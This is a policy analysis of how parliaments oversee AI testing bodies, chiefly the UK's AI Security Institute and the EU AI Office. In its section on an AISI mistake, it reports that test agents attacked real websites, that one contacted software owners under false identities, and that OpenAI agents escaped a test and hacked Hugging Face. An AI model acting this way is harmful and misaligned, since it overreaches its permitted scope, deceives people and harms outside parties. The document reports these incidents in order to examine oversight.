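AISI began with a broad mandate. According to the government's 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control.

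Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, narrowed that mandate on February 14, 2025, when he announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also set up a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

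Kyle was less clear about whether he had changed anything. In the February 14 release, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament, he described the new name as a better reflection of the priorities the institute's team had "always focussed on". This could be a fair account of the researchers' work, if they had never spent much time on bias, but not of their mandate, because the 2023 announcement had named bias as one of the risks to study. A minister who says he is stopping some work can expect a committee to ask which projects will end and where the staff will go, but he may avoid those questions by saying that nothing has changed.

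There is no sign that Kyle consulted Parliament before announcing his decision. The Commons had been in recess since the day before his speech, and he wrote to Onwurah about the decision on February 24, its first day back. He could have told MPs before the recess. Onwurah's committee published the letter on March 12, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

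Kyle had no legal duty to consult anyone, because no statute set AISI's task. His instruction to move the institute towards the government's priorities was politicization in the technical sense, but he gave it openly and under his own name, so MPs who disliked the change knew whom to blame. By contrast, nobody has released an instruction for the halt to CAISI's publications.

Moving a subject out of one body's remit works only if someone else takes it on. Kyle said that other DSIT programmes would deal with bias and discrimination, but DSIT ceased to exist 17 months later. The fact sheet on the reorganisation assigns responsibility for misinformation to the culture department and does not mention bias. Civil servants may well be continuing the work somewhere, but an MP would have to find out where. The subject still matters to Parliament. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* recounts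 that a human rights committee's report that September included discrimination among the main risks.

The February 2025 release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the British economy. The same minister was then responsible for both this partnership and the institute that tested Anthropic's models, so an embarrassing finding could have made the partnership awkward for him. Nothing suggests that the agreement affected any test.

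### The promised statute

In 2024, before AISI was a year old, the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* recounts that the committee asked the next government to identify any developer that had refused. Refusals went against an agreement developers had made at the Bletchley Park summit, but testing was voluntary and the institute could not enforce the agreement.

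A new Labour government replied in January 2025, agreeing that Britain needed legislation on AI and saying it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. It also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its voluntary collaboration with developers, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. This was a limited promise, because such a statute could have secured AISI's existence without giving it a right to test anything.

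The government then talked about the promise less and less. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister talked about existing regulators instead (Parallel Parliament). In October, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the consultation had reportedly slipped into the new year, and that they expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems already in use (UK Parliament). In a Commons debate that December, a minister said that the government wanted AI laws that balanced growth with safety and could adapt to change (Parallel Parliament, 2025), a statement that did not commit it to any particular bill or to introducing one at all.

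By September 2026 AISI still had no statutory power. The prime minister, the minister and the department had all changed since the promise was made. Because the promise had never become law, the new ministers could drop it without repealing anything or explaining themselves to Parliament. A private member's bill on superintelligence was before Parliament that autumn, but such bills rarely pass without government support.

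### What two committees proposed in 2026

Two parliamentary committees tried to revive the idea of legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, reported on September 14. Byrne's committee, by then named after the new business department, published *Guardrails for Growth* in November.

| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | *Guardrails for Growth* |
|---|---|---|
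| Proposed law | A broad AI bill covering the whole supply chain | An AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament |
| Main concern | Harm to people's rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy | Dangerous systems that nobody can stop or recall |
| New regulator | One AI regulator able to set codes of practice and impose sanctions | A regulator separate from AISI, able to pause training and block releases |
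| AISI | Voluntary access and no statutory power | Technical evidence for ministers' decisions |

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that British law mostly applies once an AI system is in use, which leaves the responsibility with users instead of designers. No regulator can require testing before release or block the release of a dangerous system. The committee proposes duties that increase with the level of risk. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the committee wants to ban some uses, such as those involving subliminal techniques.

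Byrne's committee focused on the most capable models. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it, according to SCL. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discouraged staff from raising concerns. The committee identified ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no statutory right to access models, no compulsory incident reporting and poor protection for whistleblowers.

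The report proposes that ministers decide how much risk society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

There are two good reasons to keep the tester and the regulator apart. A regulator that has approved a model may not want its own testers to find a serious flaw in that model later. A separate regulator would also need accurate findings to defend its decisions in court, so it would have both the knowledge and the motive to complain about a careless test, a combination that almost nobody outside AISI has at present.

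However, the separation might not keep AISI on friendly terms with developers. If an AISI finding could lead the regulator to halt a product launch, developers would treat AISI's testers as inspectors whatever their legal status. The regulator would also need its own expert testers to check developers' claims, and the two bodies would compete for the same few people. Legislators could reduce this competition by letting the regulator commission tests from AISI, but the regulator would then depend heavily on work it could not check.

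None of the ten weaknesses concerns AISI's own work, although the committee argues that the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. A law that fixed all ten could still leave MPs unable to find out whether AISI spent three hours or thirty on a test. A clause giving the NAO or a cleared reviewer access to a sample of AISI's test records would fill that gap cheaply.

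The government has offered little in reply. It normally has two months to answer a committee. In *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, Privacy International complains that the deadline for the human rights report passed "with no commitments". Privacy International is a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, so it isn't neutral. The reply to *Guardrails for Growth* would not normally be due until January 2027.

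Burnham responded to some of the same concerns when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of select committee chairs, in November. He wants countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and he offered AISI's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. For now he is asking companies to cooperate rather than requiring them to. He hopes for an international agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Byrne's committee had warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

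### The case for staying voluntary

The best argument against giving AISI legal powers is that developers may share more with a partner than with an inspector. A law can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't as easily make engineers explain the model's weaknesses or switch off its safeguards promptly. In his September letter, de Zoete credited AISI's "trusted relationships" with giving it access to models that represented large advances across the industry, as Mint reported.

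AISI's voluntary status might help with recruitment too. Researchers may join to study unreleased models and publish what they learn, and a regulator's paperwork and lawsuits might appeal to them less. This is mostly guesswork and could easily be wrong, since a guaranteed right to test the newest models might attract more researchers than voluntary access that a company could withdraw at any time.

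The argument is stronger for the quality of cooperation than for access itself. A legal right to test would give AISI less reason to withhold harsh findings for fear of losing access, and AISI could still build friendly relations with engineers. Banks must open their books to regulators and still talk to them informally. But a British law would have much less force if a foreign government were withholding the models, as apparently happened in September 2026.

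### Access that depends on Washington

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The report is therefore better supported than most accounts of what happened inside CAISI. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing.

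The senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", ITPro reported. A few months earlier, however, AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release, and in July it had published joint results with CAISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3. That access is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless American reviews had come first and finished quickly. The policy may also have been newer than the official suggested.

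An American review could leave AISI very little time to test a model, even if it did not shut AISI out completely. If the review ended a day before the model's release, AISI could truthfully say that it had access before release, even though it had no time to run a serious test. Parliament should therefore ask how many days AISI had with each model, as well as whether it had access.

The British government avoided saying whether AISI had lost any access to models. It emphasised that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and with developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had a diplomatic reason to play down the problem. Burnham was at the United Nations that week promoting AISI as a leader in international AI safety, which would be harder if the institute could not get the newest models.

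In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, according to The Indian Express. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". These remarks were more candid than the September statement, but he still did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or on what conditions the Americans had agreed to share.

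British law could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make access for AISI a condition of selling an AI model in Britain, which would stop a developer from refusing for its own convenience. But if the US government forbade the company to share the model, the company would have to break one country's law or keep the product out of Britain. Britain has no major developer, so British businesses might suffer more from a withdrawal than the company would. Parliament could still require ministers to report every major model released in Britain without an AISI test and say who prevented the test. The science committee asked for something very similar in 2024, but two years later MPs still had to learn about a withheld model from the Financial Times.

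### A mistake that AISI disclosed

Two events in 2026 tested how much outsiders can learn about AISI when something important happens. The first was an embarrassing mistake in July. AISI had given AI agents unrestricted internet access during cyber tests, and some of them attacked real websites instead of the simulated ones. This happened in 10 of 122 test runs, which Eastern Eye mistakenly reported as 10 of 122 AI systems. None of the attempts caused known harm.

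AISI disclosed the incident in August and admitted that it should have supervised the agents more closely. It stopped some of its tests, tightened its controls, and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. AISI acted well in disclosing the incident even though doing so damaged its reputation for competence.

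But this mistake was unusually hard to hide. One agent had contacted the owners of real software under false identities, so people outside AISI had evidence of it and could have complained. An abandoned biological test would leave outsiders no such evidence. AISI's candour in August is therefore only weak evidence that it would disclose a failure like an abandoned test.

Parliament's response was also disappointing. In a September 4 letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked Narayan four questions about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test and hacked Hugging Face, including what Britain required companies to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not ask about the similar mistake AISI had made with its own agents, although Narayan oversees the institute and the government was directly responsible for those agents. Committee members may have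 raised the matter elsewhere.

### A letter that the prime minister published

The second event was a letter that AISI sent Burnham one weekend in November, warning about the speed of AI development. The following Monday, he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. AISI warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was accelerating. It believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham then asked AISI to publish the letter.

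This was faster and more open than anything comparable in the United States that year. MPs could question the prime minister about his own testers' advice within days of his receiving it, and anyone could then read it. It also shows that a small institute can gain influence by being close to the prime minister.

But Burnham decided when to publish the letter, and MPs first heard the passages he chose to read. Its warning supported the new Cabinet committee on AI he was announcing and his call for international rules. If AISI had instead warned that his government's own use of AI was unsafe, or that the institute had lost access to important models, he could have kept the letter private.

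The letter also brought AISI closer to policy than some of its earlier publications had. AISI was careful not to present the findings of its December 2025 report on AI trends as policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That report included useful figures, such as an increase from minutes to several hours in the time testers needed to find a general way past a model's safeguards. Less than a year later, the prime minister was using AISI's judgement to argue for a treaty, and IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reported that AISI would soon propose international standards. AISI's staff may be the best people for this work, but they will also find it harder to publish results that undermine a policy they helped to design.

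A fixed rule would make Parliament's access to such warnings less dependent on the prime minister. The Office for Budget Responsibility publishes its forecasts whether or not they help the chancellor. Similarly, AISI's director could send any formal warning about a serious risk to a lead committee at the same time as the prime minister, with a deadline for any security redactions. The director might then write more cautiously or pass on bad news by telephone, but Parliament would at least receive the warnings that were put in writing.

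## The European Union: oversight of the AI Office

The EU's AI Office has the legal basis and the powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The 2024 AI Act sets its tasks, and companies cannot opt out of its supervision if they offer general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different jobs, such as those behind ChatGPT) in the EU. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the Office to investigate these companies, test their models and order changes. The Commission can also fine them up to €15m or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

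Legally, however, the Office is part of the Commission. The amended Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference in it to the Office means the Commission. The Commission would need a new law to drop the Office's tasks, but it can replace the Office's head or reassign its testers without one.

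EU lawmakers recently amended the bloc's AI rules but did not make the Office independent. The European Parliament approved the amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to a summary of European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that they took effect on July 27 and expanded the Office's enforcement powers.

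### The overseers in the Act

| Overseer | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Commission | Alert the Office to a risky model | The Office need not act |
| AI Board | National governments | Give opinions on alerts | Its opinions do not bind the Commission |
| Advisory forum | Commission | Give opinions on request and publish a yearly report | It may meet only twice a year |
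| European Parliament | Voters | Question the Commission, help set its budget and change the law | It cannot dismiss the Office's head |
| European Ombudsman | European Parliament | Investigate poor administration | Its recommendations do not bind the Commission |

The scientific panel has the most technical knowledge. Its 60 experts serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Act requires them to be independent of AI companies, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from no one. But their main job is to advise and support the Office, so they are better placed to improve its tests than to report on its failings.

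National governments also limited whom the Commission could choose. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that they pressed for at least one expert from each member state and 80% from the EU or four neighbouring countries. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had someone who understood the most advanced models. The rules allowed an exception if a country had no qualified candidate, and he urged the Commission to use it.

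The AI Board has one representative from each member state. National governments have the standing to press the Commission about a neglected risk, but some of them also want to help their own AI companies. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Office provides the Board's secretariat and prepares its agenda, which makes it harder for the Board to surprise the Office.

The advisory forum includes companies, campaigners, academics and EU agencies. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. This should help, since American research suggests that an advisory committee serves the groups that have seats on it. The forum gives opinions when the Board or the Commission asks for them, and it can also record disagreements in its public yearly report.

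Confidentiality rules limit what these overseers can tell the public. Panel members must keep what they learn in their work confidential, and the 2024 Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets. A panel member who learned that the Office had abandoned a test after three hours might therefore be unable to say so publicly.

The 2024 Act also requires the Commission to evaluate the Office by August 2028 and report to Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. The evaluation must cover whether the Office has enough powers and resources. A wider report on the Act, due a year later, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it. MEPs could use both reports to argue for more independence. But the Commission will in effect be reviewing itself, and it could conclude that the Office needs more staff without examining whether its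 tests were any good.

### What happens after an alert

The panel's formal warning about an AI model is called a *qualified alert*. Under *Article 90* of the Act as adopted in 2024, and a 2025 regulation excerpted in Springlex's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert works as follows:

1. The panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for models with systemic risk, which carry extra duties.
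2. At least a simple majority of the panel's members vote for an alert. With all 60 seats filled, that means 31 people.
3. The panel writes down the facts, its reasons and a contact point at the company. It can include information it has gathered on its own initiative.
4. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface.
5. The Commission decides whether to investigate, and has to inform the AI Board before it uses its powers.
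6. If it does investigate, it can demand documents, test the model or require the company to reduce the risk. The Office must tell the Board about any such measure.

The fifth step is the weak one. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers, but it doesn't have to act, meet any deadline, or explain a decision to do nothing. The amended Act tasks the Board with advising on alerts, so the Board should hear about them even if the Commission does nothing, but Article 90 doesn't require anyone to tell Parliament.

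One worried person can raise an informal fire alarm, for example by leaking to a journalist, but an alert from the panel needs wider agreement. If 20 members who understood biological weapons all thought a model was dangerous, they would still have to persuade 11 colleagues. This makes an alert slower but more credible. The panel is also better informed than most outsiders, because the 2024 Act lets it ask the Commission to demand information from a company on its behalf.

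The panel also sends its complaints about companies to the Office, and does not report to legislators on the Office's own work. If the Office tested a model carelessly and found nothing, the panel could send an alert about that model, but the Office would receive the criticism and advise on how to respond. The alert would be much more useful for monitoring the Office if a parliamentary committee received a version without sensitive details.

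No alert was publicly known by the end of November 2026. But Article 90 does not require alerts to be published, so the panel may have sent one that the Commission investigated or ignored. The Office could report the number of alerts and its response to each without revealing anything dangerous.

Help Net Security describes other channels that the Commission has set up. Staff and contractors of AI companies can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Members of the public have to give their names, and cannot use the general complaints tool to report breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Businesses that build on another company's model can report those breaches through a separate channel. All of these channels concern companies' conduct. A tester at the Office who wanted to report a half-hearted evaluation would have to use the EU's general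 whistleblowing rules for officials. Those rules cover illegal activity and serious failures of duty, so they might not cover a test that stopped too early.

### The dispute over the code of practice

Outsiders have complained most about the Office's handling of the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act, so a weak code would weaken the Office's supervision. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

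In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, claimed that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting of the AI Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that model developers, including fifteen American companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had attended special workshops with the experts leading the work. The campaigners said other groups could do little at their own workshops except vote with emojis for questions they liked. A Commission spokesman denied favouritism and said everyone had "the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels".

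That reply is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own description of the process, which confirms that the Commission invited developers to dedicated workshops because the code was mainly for them. This reason is reasonable, since the drafters needed to know what developers could do, but the workshops did give developers an extra channel. The campaigners' account should also be qualified somewhat, because all participants could send written comments within two weeks of a meeting.

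The companies' extra access does not by itself show that they changed the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* drew on insider interviews and lobbying papers to argue that the companies had won a much weaker text than they might have faced. But the group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the companies themselves complained that the drafts were too restrictive. Meta never signed the code. Better evidence of capture would be a series of drafts in which safety requirements disappeared just after the developers' workshops, with no technical reason for the changes.

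The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped with the process. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. One contractor, Wavestone, had announced in 2023 that it would help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Microsoft gave it a partner award the following year. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which earns a lot from selling AI services. The Commission's tender rules barred contractors with conflicting interests that might affect their work. These ties are a good reason to ask how the Commission checked for conflicts, but they do not show that the consultants altered the code. No ruling on the complaint is publicly known.

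According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission published the code in July 2025 and, together with the AI Board, judged it adequate.

### An MEP's complaint

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, raised a more specific problem with the Commission. The Act requires developers to keep information about the energy their models use, including during development, but the code appeared to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could judge only whether the code as a whole was adequate.

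If the Commission is right, nobody in public office is fully responsible for any single clause of the code. The experts who wrote it answer to no voters, and the Commission can say it had to accept or reject the whole text. Lagodinsky complained to the Ombudsman in October 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, then asked the Commission to explain its position and meet her office by March 20, 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

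The European Ombudswoman closed the inquiry in October 2026, almost a year after the complaint, and encouraged the Commission to meet the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026)). Lagodinsky could make his case because he had two public texts to compare, but an MEP who suspected that the Office had tested a model badly would have no comparable texts to send her.

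MEPs have stronger powers when they act together. The Commission has to answer their questions, and since 2024 two parliamentary committees have run a joint working group on how the Act works in practice. But Parliament's strongest sanction is to dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds vote, and it is very unlikely to do that over a careless test. The working group is more likely to influence the Office by embarrassing the Commission or proposing changes to the law.

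### What the Ombudsman can and cannot do

The Ombudsman has looked into several complaints about the Commission's work on AI. In November 2026 she asked it to be more transparent in developing EU standards for AI (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She also took up a complaint from four civil society groups about the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe. The Commission said he would suspend his work on several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027 (Agence Europe, *European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026). Neither case concerns the Office's testing of models.

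The European Ombudsman's office has about 75 staff and received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025, according to The Brussels Times (*Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*). It could investigate why the AI Office refused to release a document, but it would struggle to judge whether a cyber test was thorough.

The Commission may withhold a document even after the European Ombudsman clearly finds maladministration. When someone requested a report on risks at the social media platform X, the Commission refused to assess whether it could release any of it, even after the Ombudsman recommended that it make that assessment. In May 2026 she confirmed her finding of maladministration, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*. That case involved the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms eventually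 to publish such reports. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 contains no similar duty to publish the AI Office's evaluations of models, so anyone requesting one would probably have a weaker case.

The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, would be better suited to examining the Office's work. Its 2024 report on AI was about investment and came out before the Office had any enforcement powers. An audit could usefully examine staffing, including how many employees can break a model's safeguards. In 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people at the Office, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators.

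### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its new powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

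Outsiders can check the results of the second set by seeing whether each company publishes its summary, but they can't check the results of the first because the Commission has not named the recipients. Critics may therefore find it easier to get the Office to pursue missing paperwork than poor safety tests, although the safety tests matter more. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. Parliament would learn much more about the Office's competence from a published evaluation than from any number of requests.

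The Commission also has to consider the United States, where most leading developers are based. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890m fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its AI powers firmly. A Commission official said the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers. The Google fine suggests the Commission doesn't always give way to such pressure, but it has yet to face the same choice over an AI model.

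If commissioners overruled the Office's testers to avoid a trade dispute, outsiders might never know. The Commission is legally both the testers' employer and the decision-maker, so it would announce only that it had decided not to act. Parliament could reveal such a disagreement by requiring the Office to send it a technical assessment, with dangerous details removed, before the commissioners decide on a penalty.
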